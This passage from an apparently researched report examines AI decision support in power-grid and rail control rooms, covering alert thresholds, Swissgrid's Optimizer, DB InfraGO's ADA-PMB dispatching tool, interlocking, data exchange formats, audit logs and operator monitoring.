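A fixed budget is a crude way to limit alarms because it treats a possible blackout the same as a small extra cost. A better rule compares the expected loss from sending an alert with the expected loss from not sending one, much like the earlier comparison between a preventive action and a possible overload.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's plan fails without help, *C* the loss from that failure and *K* the loss from interrupting the operator, including the risk to whatever they were working on. If the AI does not interrupt, the expected loss is *p* × *C*.

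An alert doesn't always help, so let *q* be the chance that an alerted operator prevents a failure that would otherwise happen. An alert then costs *K* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *C*. That is less than *p* × *C* when:

*p* > *K* / (*q* × *C*)

Here are some invented cases:

| Situation | Cost of failure (*C*) | Cost of interruption (*K*) | Chance the operator prevents it (*q*) | Alert if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
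| Calm shift, 35 minutes' warning | €50,000 | €400 | 80% | 1% |
| Storm, operator already busy | €50,000 | €4,000 | 80% | 10% |
| Calm shift, 10 minutes' warning | €50,000 | €400 | 10% | 8% |
| Calm shift, minor error | €1,000 | €400 | 80% | 50% |

A plan with a 5 percent chance of failing justifies an alert only in the first case. The third case shows why a late alarm is worth little: it takes as much attention as an early one, but the operator can rarely act on it. In the competition, the runner-up's learned module used a fixed threshold of 70 percent for how appropriate an alarm was. That was reasonable because every unwarned blackout lost the same 200 points, but a real control room needs a threshold that changes with the stakes and the operator's workload.

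The rule can also account for a limit on the number of alarms. Suppose that using the last alarm in the first case creates a 5 percent chance that the AI cannot warn about a later failure, and that this warning would have saved €40,000 on average. This adds €2,000 to the cost of interrupting, so the threshold rises from 1 to 6 percent.

All of this depends on a realistic value for *p*. If the AI puts the chance of failure at 0.5 percent when it is 3 percent, it will fail to send a needed alert on a calm shift. To check for this, engineers can group past plans by predicted chance of failure and count how many in each group failed. The costs are harder to establish, particularly *K*, and a company may have to start with operators' estimates and correct them later.

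### What Swissgrid's Optimizer leaves to the operator

Swissgrid has already automated one control-room task with AI. Its Optimizer handles control energy, the additional or reduced output that a TSO calls on at short notice to balance production and consumption and keep the frequency at 50 hertz. Previously, operators had to predict the imbalance and activate control energy in the cheapest suitable market, often without enough time to analyse all the data.

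Swissgrid's Optimizer began as a decision-support tool. Operators, who had been doing this work for decades, were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use, according to Steiner in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. The company then turned the tool into an autopilot, which it put into operation between January and May 2025. The Optimizer now predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check and categorise the results.

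Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite path, in which operators come to trust a tool as an adviser before it gets more authority. At Swissgrid, the advisory stage was the obstacle. Operators had to read and enter each recommendation, and automation removed that work, which took effort they could have spent on the decision itself.

The task also suits automation better than most. Activations are frequent, software can measure the quantities involved, and a poor activation often costs only money. A mistake in splitting a substation next to a maintenance crew could endanger people, so the Optimizer's success is weak evidence for automating switching. Steiner is a communication manager at Swissgrid, and the article gives no figures for savings, error rates or interventions.

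Whether the Optimizer counts as Level 2 or Level 3A on EASA's scale depends on how operators check its activations. If they watch activations as they happen and can stop one, they are overseeing the system. If they review them an hour later, they can improve the settings for the next day but can't stop a mistaken activation. Mussi and colleagues describe the same range in plans for dividing airspace among controllers, from "management by consent", where the AI acts only with approval, to full automation, where people revise a plan after the software has put it into effect.

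The operator's remaining work also has to be worth doing. Mussi and colleagues warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring, which makes people less engaged. They argue that the tasks left to people should form a sensible role with a purpose those people can see. Categorising results could meet that standard if it helps to decide when the autopilot needs changing, but it is only paperwork if nobody uses the categories.

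### Taking back control

An operator who only watches will eventually have to take over, probably in a difficult situation. Suppose a control room handles 1,000 events a year, and the AI learns to resolve 980 of them. The operator now handles only the 20 that the AI couldn't resolve, without the routine cases that used to show how the grid was behaving that week. Operators may also lose skill over the years, but taking over can be hard from the first day, because even a highly skilled operator may not know what the AI has just been doing.

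In the competition paper, Marot and colleagues describe operators who have stopped monitoring in real time and, when they suddenly have to intervene, don't know what or where the problem is. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop". An early alarm helps, but the right amount of warning depends on the remedy. In an earlier example, a power plant needed 45 minutes to reduce its output and a switching step took five. With the competition's ideal warning of 35 minutes, the operator has 30 minutes to study the situation before switching, but it is already too late to use the plant. If the operator needs 15 minutes to understand the problem before calling the plant, the alarm has to come an hour ahead, which earns zero points under the competition's formula. Control rooms should therefore set the warning time by the slowest action the operator might need, plus the time to understand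 the problem.

The operator also needs to know what the AI has already tried. In one scenario, the runner-up in the competition took a long series of actions that moved the grid far from its normal topology before failing. A person taking over at that point would have had to work with a configuration that no operator had chosen. A useful handover would list the switches the AI has changed, the problem it cannot solve, and the actions still available, including the latest time to start each one.

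Operators shouldn't have to take everything back at once. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the fallback to allow very fine control, so an operator could take over one substation while the software manages the rest of the region. That reduces the operator's workload when the pressure is greatest, but the operator and the AI then share control just when they are most likely to interfere with each other. The software should treat the operator's substation as fixed until the operator gives it back, and show clearly who controls what.

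### Who is responsible

Marot and colleagues' 2020 paper leaves responsibility with the operators and requires the assistant to make clear who is in charge and to help operators explain their decisions. EASA similarly considers accountability unchanged from current practice at Levels 1 and 2. This arrangement is simple and works well when the operator chooses an action from a list, because someone with time to compare three plans can fairly be held accountable for picking one.

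Holding the operator responsible becomes harder to defend as the operator's part in the decision shrinks. We normally hold people responsible for an outcome if they could have known about it and could have done something to change it. An operator who gets an alarm for the wrong region ten minutes before a blackout effectively meets neither condition. Rules that still hold that operator responsible protect the company and the supplier without making the grid safer.

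In a conference paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. It also listed who remains responsible under advanced automation among the questions for regulators to put to applicants. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations with no human user present. Mussi and colleagues, writing about all three sectors, say it is still unclear how far adequate oversight is feasible, even as laws increasingly require it.

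A fairer arrangement would give each party responsibility for what it can control. Operators would answer for how they respond to a usable warning and for any action they choose or approve. The managers who let the software act alone would answer for that decision, for the alert threshold and for having enough people on shift to take over. The developer would answer for defects and misleading confidence estimates. With the Optimizer, an operator wouldn't be to blame for a single bad activation among many automatic ones, but could be for ignoring a pattern of bad results found during the regular checks.

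Mussi and colleagues note that grid companies' operating rules already designate a lead operator in advance when several have to coordinate, for instance by geographic area. The same rules could state whether a person or software holds each function at any moment, and which manager authorised the software to hold it. After an incident, investigators could then check whether the person in charge had enough information and time to act.

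## Decision support for rail traffic controllers

Much of a rail dispatcher's work is deciding which train goes first. Software can compare the possible sequences in seconds, but the dispatcher may have only a few minutes to use the result, and on many railways someone else has to carry out the decision. In Germany, the signaller does this by operating the switches and signals.

### Two trains and one track

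In this invented example, an express and a regional train approach the same stretch of single track from opposite ends. The regional train is on time and ready to enter at 10:00. The express is 10 minutes late and will reach the other end at 10:04. The regional train takes 9 minutes to cross the stretch and the express takes 5. The signaller needs a minute between them to set the next route.

If the regional train goes first, it clears the track at 10:09 and the express enters at 10:10, after a 6-minute wait. If the express goes first, it also clears the track at 10:09, and the regional train enters at 10:10 instead of 10:00.

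| First train | Express delay | Regional delay | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 16 min | 0 min | 16 min |
| Express | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min |

Sending the regional train first adds 6 minutes of delay, 4 fewer than the other order. If each train carries 120 people, that is 720 passenger-minutes of delay instead of 1,200.

Suppose 20 of the express passengers want to catch a 10:20 train, changing trains takes four minutes, and the next connection is an hour later. If the express goes first, it reaches their station at 10:15 and they make the connection. If it goes second, it arrives at 10:21 and they each lose an hour. Letting the regional train go first then causes 100 × 6 + 20 × 60 = 1,800 passenger-minutes of delay, so the express should now go first, as it should even with only nine connecting passengers.

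A third option is to send the regional train first and hold the connecting train until 10:25. If 80 people are already on board the connecting train, they lose 400 passenger-minutes, the 20 connecting passengers lose 100 and the other 100 express passengers lose 600. The total of 1,100 is slightly lower than the total for sending the express first. But the dispatcher may need the agreement of the company that runs the connecting train, and the hold may make that train late for a single-track section on its own route.

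The software's advice therefore depends on which delays it counts. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes two tools with different goals. ADA-PMB advises the dispatchers who manage the tracks and is meant to improve punctuality across the whole network. KI Dispo advises the train companies' own dispatchers and is meant to improve punctuality as passengers experience it. In the example, two such tools could reasonably recommend opposite orders.

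### What ADA-PMB recommends

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs the tracks, develops ADA-PMB. According to slides by Richta (2025), who leads the team, ADA-PMB recommends where one train should overtake another, in what order trains should merge onto a shared track, where trains should pass each other on a single-track line and when a train should change tracks. In Berlin it also suggested where trains should turn around.

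The software describes the possible train movements as variables and inequalities, then searches for the combination with the least total delay at the trains' scheduled stops. It uses branch and bound, a method that divides the possibilities into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better plan than the best one so far. The software makes limited use of machine learning. One model suggests speed profiles for the trains, which improves performance by up to about 10 percent. The team also tested a model that predicts whether two trains should swap places, but left it out because it brought no significant improvement.

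The search must finish within 60 seconds in mixed traffic and 30 seconds on suburban lines, so it often stops before proving that its plan is the best. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) gives an example target that at least 90 percent of runs at peak times should end with a gap of no more than 10 percent. For a plan with 100 minutes of delay, a 10 percent gap means that no possible plan has less than 90 minutes. Both figures depend on the forecast, and so much can change that the software usually looks only 20 minutes ahead, though it looks further on single-track lines where the passing places are far apart.

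A dispatcher using ADA-PMB can accept or reject each recommendation and send the developers anonymous feedback. The published descriptions don't include a way to set part of a plan and request a new search, as grid operators can in the intraday pattern. A dispatcher who knows about the 20 connecting passengers therefore has to work out the alternative without the tool's help.

DB InfraGO is piloting the tool on live traffic. The first pilot began on the Berlin suburban network in 2020 and has since ended. By November 2025, the tool was active around Frankfurt, between Munich and Lindau, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, and in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025).

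The best published evidence of its effect concerns recommendations for merging trains around Frankfurt. Trains ran as recommended in 7,183 of 10,231 cases, or about 70 percent. Richta reports that following a recommendation improved a train's punctuality by an estimated 100 seconds on average. The gain varied widely. It was largest at Hanau West and small at Frankfurt's main station.

These numbers probably overstate the tool's benefit. In many of the 7,183 cases, the dispatcher might have chosen the same order without it. Dispatchers may also have ignored the advice mostly when traffic was already disrupted, which would make the cases where they followed it look better. Showing the recommendations only on randomly chosen days would give a much clearer estimate of the benefit.

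### Advice that expires within minutes

ADA-PMB's recommendations appear in a separate window. The dispatcher reads one, looks up the trains in the main control system, decides whether the advice makes sense and phones the signaller. In the example above, suppose the forecast for the express arrives at 9:55. The calculation may not finish until 9:56. If the dispatcher then needs 90 seconds to find and judge the conflict and the call takes another minute, the call ends at 9:58:30, 90 seconds before the regional train departs. A busy phone line could use up that time.

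Each recommendation therefore shows how much time is left to reach the signaller. Even so, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* acknowledges that recommendations go unused because of this procedure, especially when there are many conflicts at once. Dispatchers are least able to work out every order by hand in those situations.

The advice can also change before anyone has acted on it, because the software issues new recommendations every minute. If the express in the example will now arrive at 10:01 instead of 10:04, sending it first causes 14 minutes of total delay and sending it second causes 16, which reverses the better order. A dispatcher who has just phoned the signaller would have to call back to save two minutes. The software should keep its earlier advice unless the new order would save enough time to justify another call.

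DB InfraGO plans to remove most of the calls. In the new design, a warning symbol appears beside the conflict in the main control system. The dispatcher clicks on it, sees the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. An accepted recommendation then appears on the screen of the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. The two only need to talk if they disagree. In November 2025, the company was aiming to integrate the recommendations by December 2026 and to complete the digital workflow by the end of 2027.

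On parts of the Munich–Lindau line there is no separate dispatcher. Railway Gazette International explains that the signaller there receives the recommendation, decides, checks that the movement is safe and authorises it. This saves the phone call, but it also removes a colleague who might have noticed a poor plan.

### The time–distance graph and its edges

Dispatchers commonly follow traffic on a time–distance graph, which plots each train's position along the route against time. A moving train appears as a line whose slope shows its speed. On single track, two trains travelling in opposite directions conflict if their lines cross between stations. The dispatcher resolves the conflict by delaying one train so that the lines cross at a station with a second track.

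The graph makes this kind of conflict easy to see, and an assistant can draw its plan over the forecast. In DB InfraGO's examples, solid lines show the forecast and dashed lines show the optimised plan. But each graph covers only one route. In the example, the connecting train leaves on another line, so a dispatcher looking at the graph for the single track would not see the missed connection.

The software also calculates for only part of the network at a time. Covering the whole network would take too long, so DB InfraGO divides the network into areas, preferably at places where the order of trains no longer changes, such as the start of a double-track line. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* shows what can go wrong, using an example with three trains and two areas. In area A, the software has one train overtake another. The software for area B is still working with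 the old order and makes an oncoming train wait a long time for both to pass. Once area A passes on the new order, the software for area B can find a better place for the trains to meet.

In this exchange, area B receives the new times of trains about to enter it, but it can't ask area A to change their order, even if a small delay in A would prevent a large one in B. The areas also finish their calculations at different times, so their plans may take several rounds to agree. A dispatcher near the boundary could see advice change because of a decision in the next area, and would need to know about that decision to understand the change.

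The decision may also affect several train companies. If the express belongs to Deutsche Bahn and the regional train to a competitor, the competitor has reason to ask why its punctual train had to wait. DB InfraGO says its tool treats all companies equally, and Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, checks it for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains. Equal treatment is harder to define if software counts passengers, because a rule that always favours the fuller train would regularly favour a company that runs long, busy expresses, even without naming any company.

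### Systems in Switzerland, France and Europe's Rail

The Swiss railway SBB already uses a traffic-management system called the Rail Control System. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say it provides real-time monitoring and dynamic routing options, while people remain responsible for rescheduling. They note that such systems rely mostly on operations research, the same family of mathematical methods at the core of ADA-PMB.

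SNCF's part of the French CAB project is a prototype whose test case is a disruption that begins when a passenger feels unwell on a train. The dispatcher can propose a different solution, as in CAB's grid version but not in ADA-PMB. However, the data come from a simulator, and Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues had not yet evaluated the final prototype with its users when they described the design in 2024.

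Europe's Rail is considering automating the next step, turning a dispatching decision into a route for a train. Its *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (2025) defines the concept and lists use cases, so there is no tool yet for a dispatcher to correct. The partnership has also studied traffic controllers directly, but in the context of semi-automatic train driving, which changes their work without advising them on which train should go first. That study, the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), draws on a simulation with participants in several roles, expert input and a passenger survey.

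### Experiments in Flatland

Much of the research on machine learning for dispatching uses Flatland, an open-source simulator. It began at SBB and now has its own association, according to the FOSDEM talk *The Flatland Framework* (2025). Flatland represents a railway as a grid of cells, each with room for one train. At every time step, a train can go forward, turn left or right, stop, or carry on as before. Trains break down at random, and the software has to get the others to their destinations without creating a deadlock, in which trains block each other permanently.

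*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) describes two trained models. One decides when a train may set out, and the other decides at each switch whether the train should follow its planned path, take another or stop. The researchers separated the decisions because a train sets out only once but moves many times, so a single model gets little practice with departures.

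They tested the system on 50 simulated networks at each of five traffic levels, from 7 to 80 trains. With up to 10 trains, it did about as well as most of the simpler methods. With 80, about half the trains arrived, nearly twice as many as with the other methods. On average, no more than four trains deadlocked, and most of the other trains that didn't arrive never set out. When the team replaced the departure model with a simple rule, deadlocks became much more common in heavy traffic, so holding trains back was important to the result.

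No railway would accept a plan that leaves almost half its trains at the start. The simulation exaggerates the problem because it ends after a fixed time and counts trains that are still waiting as cancelled. It is also unusually crowded, with around 64 of the 80 trains active at the busiest moment. But it is too easy in another respect, because all the trains run at the same speed. On real lines, a common reason for overtaking is that a fast train has caught up with a slow one, which happens in the simulation only when something has broken down. Castagna and colleagues gave arrivals priority over punctuality, and delays grew as traffic increased.

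*Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling* (Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart, 2026) describes a method in which separate train agents learn from a solver that has information about the whole network. The method performed up to 23 percent better than an earlier learning method on difficult cases.

A method without machine learning may be easier for dispatchers to steer. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatch* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026), trains reserve track a short time ahead and fixed rules settle conflicts. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for a local decision and adjust the settings within limits. The rules also prevent any train from waiting indefinitely, though the experiments showed a steady trade-off between this kind of fairness and efficiency. Because fixed rules give the same answer in the same situation, a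 dispatcher could learn to predict their decisions.

All of these results come from simulations without dispatchers. Ließner and colleagues state that their evidence includes no real signalling, timetable constraints or user studies. CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET's simulators can now support tests with people and that the project has protocols for measuring workload and trust, but it gives no results from rail dispatchers. Egli (*Flatland-rl*, May 2026) announced a new competition open to both reinforcement learning and operations research. It should allow a fairer comparison of the algorithms, but it won't show whether a dispatcher can use their advice in 90 seconds.

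### What interlocking stops

A bad recommendation from any of these systems should not cause a collision, because neither the assistant nor the dispatcher directly controls the signals. The interlocking, a safety system between them and the train, links switches and signals so that conflicting movements cannot have permission at the same time.

In the example, the signaller requests a route for the regional train. The interlocking checks that the track is clear, that the switches are in the right position and that no conflicting route is set. It then locks the switches and allows the signal to clear. If the signaller now requests a route for the express from the other end, the signal there stays red until the regional train has left the track and its route has been released. The interlocking applies the same checks whether the request began as a dispatcher's idea or an AI system's recommendation.

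| Error in the advice | Does the interlocking stop it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Send both trains onto the single track at once | Yes | The second train waits at a red signal |
| Move a switch in a route already set for a train | Yes | The switch stays locked |
| Send the trains in the worse order | No | More delay or a missed connection |
| Use a forecast that is several minutes old | No | A train waits for another that is not coming yet |
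| Fill a station with trains that cannot leave | No | Deadlock |

Deadlock is the most serious remaining error. Suppose a single-track line has a two-track station in the middle. Two eastbound trains occupy both station tracks. A westbound train leaves the eastern end and stops outside the station because there is no free track. The eastbound trains can't leave because the westbound train is in their way. Each movement was safe when the signaller authorised it, but now at least one train has to reverse. To prevent this, the dispatcher or the assistant has to look several movements ahead.

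Richta told Railway Gazette International that hard-wired protocols in the signalling centres ensure that staff can never authorise an unsafe movement, which is a fair description of normal operation. When equipment fails, signallers on many railways can give a driver spoken permission to pass a red signal, and safety then depends much more on people following the procedure. The interlocking also cannot detect a maintenance crew, so staff have to block the track first. An assistant that works from an outdated list of closures could therefore still recommend a dangerous route.

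### Why grid protection works differently

Substations also have interlocks, which can, for example, prevent someone from opening a switch that is not built to interrupt a current. But these interlocks check only the equipment at that substation, so an action can pass every local check and still overload a line many kilometres away.

Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 80 megawatts and have a limit of 100. An operator disconnects one of them, in the correct sequence and with no one working nearby. The 240 megawatts now flow over two lines, so each carries 120. Mussi and colleagues explain that an overloaded line heats up, expands and eventually disconnects automatically. This protects the line, but if one of the two disconnects, the last line has to carry all 240 megawatts.

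Railway interlocking acts before a train moves, usually by keeping it where it is. A grid operator can't pause the flow of power while deciding where to send it, because the flows change as soon as a switch moves. Simulating the whole network before each action is therefore a basic safety check for grid advice. The equivalent simulation for rail advice mainly protects punctuality, so it is easier to justify letting software choose the order of trains on its own, as long as every route still goes through the interlocking. Delay can also become a safety problem, for instance when a full train stands in a tunnel during a heatwave, so the software would still need a way to call a dispatcher before a deadlock forms.

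## Common vocabulary, message formats and records

An assistant built for one control room may not work in another that uses different words, network data or message formats. A company that changes supplier has the same problem within its own control room. If five assistants each had to work in eight control rooms, developers would have to build 40 custom connections. With a common format, they would need to build only 13, one for each assistant and each control room.

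### Different words for the same event

The partners in the French CAB project had to agree on a vocabulary before they could design a shared assistant. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues list the companies' terms for a situation that needs an operator's intervention, and for the way to resolve it:

| CAB's term | RTE (power) | SNCF (rail) | Dassault Aviation (aircraft) | Orange (telecoms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
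| Event | constraint | incident | failure | incident |
| Solution | parade (French for a countermeasure) | procedure, plan re-planning | procedure, unwinding | none listed |

These differences cause errors when software exchanges messages. At RTE, a "constraint" is a problem on the grid, such as an overloaded line, but to an engineer writing an optimiser, it is a condition that a plan must satisfy, such as leaving one substation unchanged. A program that receives a "constraint" from another company's software could therefore mistake a grid problem for a condition its plan must satisfy. "Agent" is also ambiguous. It means a train in the rail simulator Flatland and an AI program in AI4REALNET's grid work, so an "agent failure" could be a broken-down train or bad advice from an AI program.

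A shared word can also hide a useful distinction. CAB replaced "procedure" with "solution", but after workshops with operators, the designers split the recommendation function into one for procedures and one for solutions. They don't define the difference. A procedure is probably an already approved set of steps, such as a checklist for an engine failure, while a solution can be new. An operator would want to check a new switching plan much more carefully than an approved checklist.

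Some terms may never be shared across sectors. Decisions in the three AI4REALNET sectors are much alike, especially in rail and air traffic, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that the impacts of those decisions are largely specific to each sector. Grid and rail software can both use the word "event", but grid software will measure the consequences in megawatts above a limit and rail software will measure them in minutes of delay.

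### CAB's functions and modules

Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues count four main functions for CAB's assistant but describe only three: determining the context, interacting with the operator and providing help. Ten modules carry out these functions. When an overload is forecast, the parameter module holds the session's settings, and the context module collects and analyses data about the grid and the operator. The diagnosis module rates how serious the overload is. The workload module uses physiological signals to estimate how busy the operator is, and the communication module exchanges speech or text with the operator.

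When the operator asks for help, the recommendation module uses machine learning to offer several solutions. The knowledge module answers questions with an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the relations between them. The history module saves events, data and the actions of the operator and the assistant. The capitalisation module identifies and stores new knowledge, and the learning module retrains the recommendation algorithms.

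This division should let a company replace the recommendation module and keep the rest. But the new module could learn from past shifts only if its supplier could read the history module's records. Those records would also have to separate what operators said from what they did, because an operator may accept a plan at 14:00 and carry out a different one at 15:00 after the grid has changed. AI4REALNET's framework makes this distinction by treating operator feedback and learning from operators' actions as separate functions.

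CAB's vocabulary has had a limited trial. The team defined twelve scenarios, but by 2024 it had worked only on the one for managing an event. Another scenario is handling several events at once, where operators and software would also need terms for how the events affect each other.

### How OperatorFabric carries questions and replies

OperatorFabric, the open-source platform for task cards, provides a way to send these terms between programs and people. An exchange has five steps:

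1. An application, such as an assistant, sends a card in JSON, a text format made up of named fields.
2. OperatorFabric adds the publication time, stores the card and delivers it to the operators with the right to see it.
3. A template turns the card into a screen, with a form if the card asks a question.
4. The operator fills in the form and submits it.
5. OperatorFabric turns the reply into a "child" card and sends it to the application and to everyone who received the original.

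Every card has fixed fields, including its sender, title, start time and one of four severity levels, from "information" to "alarm". A card can also have a decision deadline. The operator sees a countdown as the deadline approaches, and the reply button stops working after it passes.

Everything else goes into a field called "data", which can hold any JSON content. A railway can therefore use the same platform as a grid company. But one supplier might enter a line's loading as a percentage and another in megawatts, and OperatorFabric would deliver both without detecting the difference.

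Each company can also design its own fields for the operator's reply. In the documentation's example, the reply records whether the operator refused the proposal, a reason from a list and a comment. A refusal in this example can also trigger a question about which option the operator would prefer, and an assistant could use the answer to search again.

Some of OperatorFabric's defaults suit daily work better than record-keeping. Suppose an assistant sends a card based on the 13:00 forecast, an operator refuses the plan, and the assistant updates the card at 14:00. OperatorFabric then deletes the operator's reply unless the sender has set the card to keep it. This makes sense on shift, since an answer about the old forecast may not apply to the new one. But engineers would want to study the refusal later, so they should save every version of the card along with its replies.

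Cards also have a size limit of 1.5 megabytes. Suppose an assistant calculates the loading of 200 lines after each of 200 possible failures, for each of 25 plans in each of 24 hours. That makes 24 million numbers, or about 96 megabytes at four bytes each. The card can hold a summary, but the full results need separate storage and a reference that still works years later.

### How InteractiveAI connects simulators and AI agents

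In the architecture that LF Energy published in February 2026, InteractiveAI, the platform that came out of CAB, provides the screen through which operators use the rest of the system. Grid2Op simulates the power grid. Between InteractiveAI and Grid2Op are a fast power-flow calculator, the AI agents, and functions that predict when an agent will fail.

In the rail version, Flatland's connector sends InteractiveAI two kinds of message while a simulation runs. "Context" messages contain the trains' positions, which the connector converts from simulator cells to map coordinates. "Event" messages report breakdowns. Other connectors bring in the AI agents' recommendations, which the operator sees alongside the map, the alerts and a history of events.

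CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes these interfaces as "standardised" and "plug-and-play". They are standard within AI4REALNET, which is useful for research, but no standards body has to approve changes to them. Replacing the simulator with a live control system is also a bigger change than replacing one agent with another, because live data can arrive late or not at all, and trains keep moving while an agent calculates. The simulator always has every train's position and can pause during the calculation.

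LF Energy acknowledges that developers rarely design research components to fit the platforms control rooms use. The AI4REALNET partners planned to combine their components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. The code is open source, and LF Energy now hosts the grid part as AINETUS. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, this means that no single organisation owns the platform. A grid company could therefore hire a new supplier to maintain the code, but its contract would also have to cover any agents the first supplier had trained and their training data.

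### Data models for grids and railways

Two programs that exchange information about a switching action need a shared way to identify the switch. The Common Information Model (CIM), an international standard, gives each piece of grid equipment an identifier and describes how it connects to the rest of the grid. European transmission system operators exchange their grid models in a format based on the CIM.

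ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, has extended this format with "Network Code profiles" for the security analysis that its members coordinate. PowSyBl's *Network Codes (NC) profiles*, part of the documentation for an open-source grid toolkit, describes separate profiles for the equipment to check, the possible failures and the remedial actions. Together, these profiles can express what RTE calls a constraint, such as an overload on one line after the loss of another, and identify the actions that might relieve it.

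ENTSO-E also has a format for planned actions, the *Remedial action schedule profile specification*, and an earlier ENTSO-E specification includes a diagram of the states a remedial action can pass through. These formats are meant to help companies coordinate with each other, so a status showing that a TSO had refused an action would describe the company's position, which could differ from an operator's opinion of the software's advice.

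Railways have railML, an open format for exchanging timetables and descriptions of tracks, trains and interlockings. It can identify the two trains and the single track in the earlier dispatching example. European rules also define messages between track and train companies, such as forecasts of when a train will reach a given point. Europe's Rail has worked on a common data model to connect the sector's formats. All of these mainly describe the railway and its traffic, so a company would probably have to design its own message for a recommended train order and the dispatcher's answer. In DB InfraGO's planned workflow, the signaller can reject a recommendation after the dispatcher has accepted it, so the message would need fields for both replies.

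### One exchange as a structured record

The record below uses the earlier example of a maintenance crew working in substation North. Plan A is to do nothing, plan B needs switching in North, and plan C needs switching in South. The other details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Existing definition |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Line forecast to be 30 MW over its limit at 17:00 | Grid profiles identify the line and any failure involved |
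| Data time | Forecast from 13:00, shown at 13:40 | OperatorFabric defines the publication time; each company defines the forecast time |
| Options | B leaves 10 MW, C leaves 12 MW, A leaves 30 MW, in that order | A grid profile defines remedial actions; each company defines the ranking |
| Uncertainty | 90 percent upper bounds: B 17 MW, C 19 MW, A 38 MW | Each company defines it |
| Operator's reply | B refused and C accepted at 13:52 | OperatorFabric delivers it; each company defines its fields |
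| Reason | Crew in North until 18:00 | Each company defines it |
| Action | Three switching steps in South by 15:20, redispatch for the remaining overload | A grid format covers scheduled actions |
| Outcome | Highest loading 97 percent | A European agreement covers impacts, but only for incidents |

The agreement in the last row is one of two from 2023, both from crisis management. CEN-CENELEC's *Two new CEN Workshop Agreements help improve the resilience of critical infrastructures* describes them. One defines the meaning of the data in crisis messages, so that a command centre's software can automatically recognise a new type of sensor. The other sets out the contents of an incident report, including what happened, the risks and impacts, the actions and the resources used. In the example, the operator prevented the overload, so there would be no incident to report and no standard record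 of the advice.

The least settled message fields are the uncertainty, the reply and the reason. OperatorFabric has room for all three but does not define what they mean. A standard for operators' feedback to AI assistants may exist, perhaps in a neighbouring industry, but grid companies probably do not widely use one, since OperatorFabric's own example does not follow one.

The outcome of 97 percent shows that plan C and the redispatch were enough, but even a complete record does not show whether the line would have overloaded without them. To find out, an engineer has to simulate the afternoon again with plan A and the actual generation and consumption, so the record should link to those data.

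### Reconstructing what the AI did

An AI assistant's advice can be hard to reproduce. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes this to models that can give different answers to the same input, and to the influence of data, configurations and policies. An audit log therefore needs to record the answer itself, as well as the input data and the versions of the model and its settings.

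This applies to conventional optimisers too. ADA-PMB stops searching after 60 seconds in mixed traffic, so an investigator who reruns the search on a faster computer might get a better plan than the dispatcher saw. Other tools make random choices during the search. Engineers can repeat those choices if they save the random seed, but saving the list the operator saw is simpler and more reliable.

Most utilities could not retrace an AI system's steps, according to an expert cited in Wilden's October 2026 article for the trade publication Utility Dive. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but the article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Engineers can use a good log to establish what the system read and did, but it is harder to establish why. If the system is an optimiser, they can examine the goals and weights that produced a plan. They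 can test a neural network by changing the inputs and seeing how the advice changes, which gives them evidence about the cause but not a complete explanation.

Language-model assistants need extra logging because they call other programs to do the calculations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* lists auditable execution paths among its requirements. In the earlier tests, an operator's request covered two lines, but the assistant proposed an action for only one. A log of the execution path could show whether the model had misread the request or received an incomplete result from a tool.

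The evidence may also be scattered. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A grid company might buy its forecasts from one firm, run another firm's model and record switching in its own control system. If the model supplier's clock is three minutes fast, the combined log could show the operator accepting a plan before the assistant had proposed it. If the company changes supplier, it could lose the old supplier's logs. Its supplier contracts should therefore require synchronised clocks and a copy of the logs in a documented format.

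The same records are used to train the assistant from feedback, and it can learn the wrong preference if the reason for a decision is missing. An investigator needs everything recorded on the afternoon in question, including the wrong clicks, while an engineer training a model needs many comparable decisions and would leave the wrong clicks out. The company should therefore keep the original log unchanged and make a separate copy for training.

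### Records that monitor operators

A log of this kind also shows how long each operator took, how often they rejected advice and whether the result was worse. Operators have reason to worry about how managers might use it, especially if the company also measures stress. AI4REALNET's public code includes a module that builds personalised models to assess cognitive performance and detect stress in real time from physiological data. By combining the module's output with the log, an employer could see who was under stress when they made a poor decision.

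OperatorFabric attributes a reply to the operator's department or company instead of the individual, but the operator may still be identifiable. If only one senior operator is on duty when the reply is sent, anyone with the shift schedule can work out who sent it. The receiving application may also get the operator's login token, depending on how the company has configured the platform.

Monitoring can also make the data inaccurate. If managers question every rejection, an operator may accept the advice on screen and then order a different action by phone. The log would record the advice as followed when it was not, and an assistant trained on it would become more confident in bad advice.

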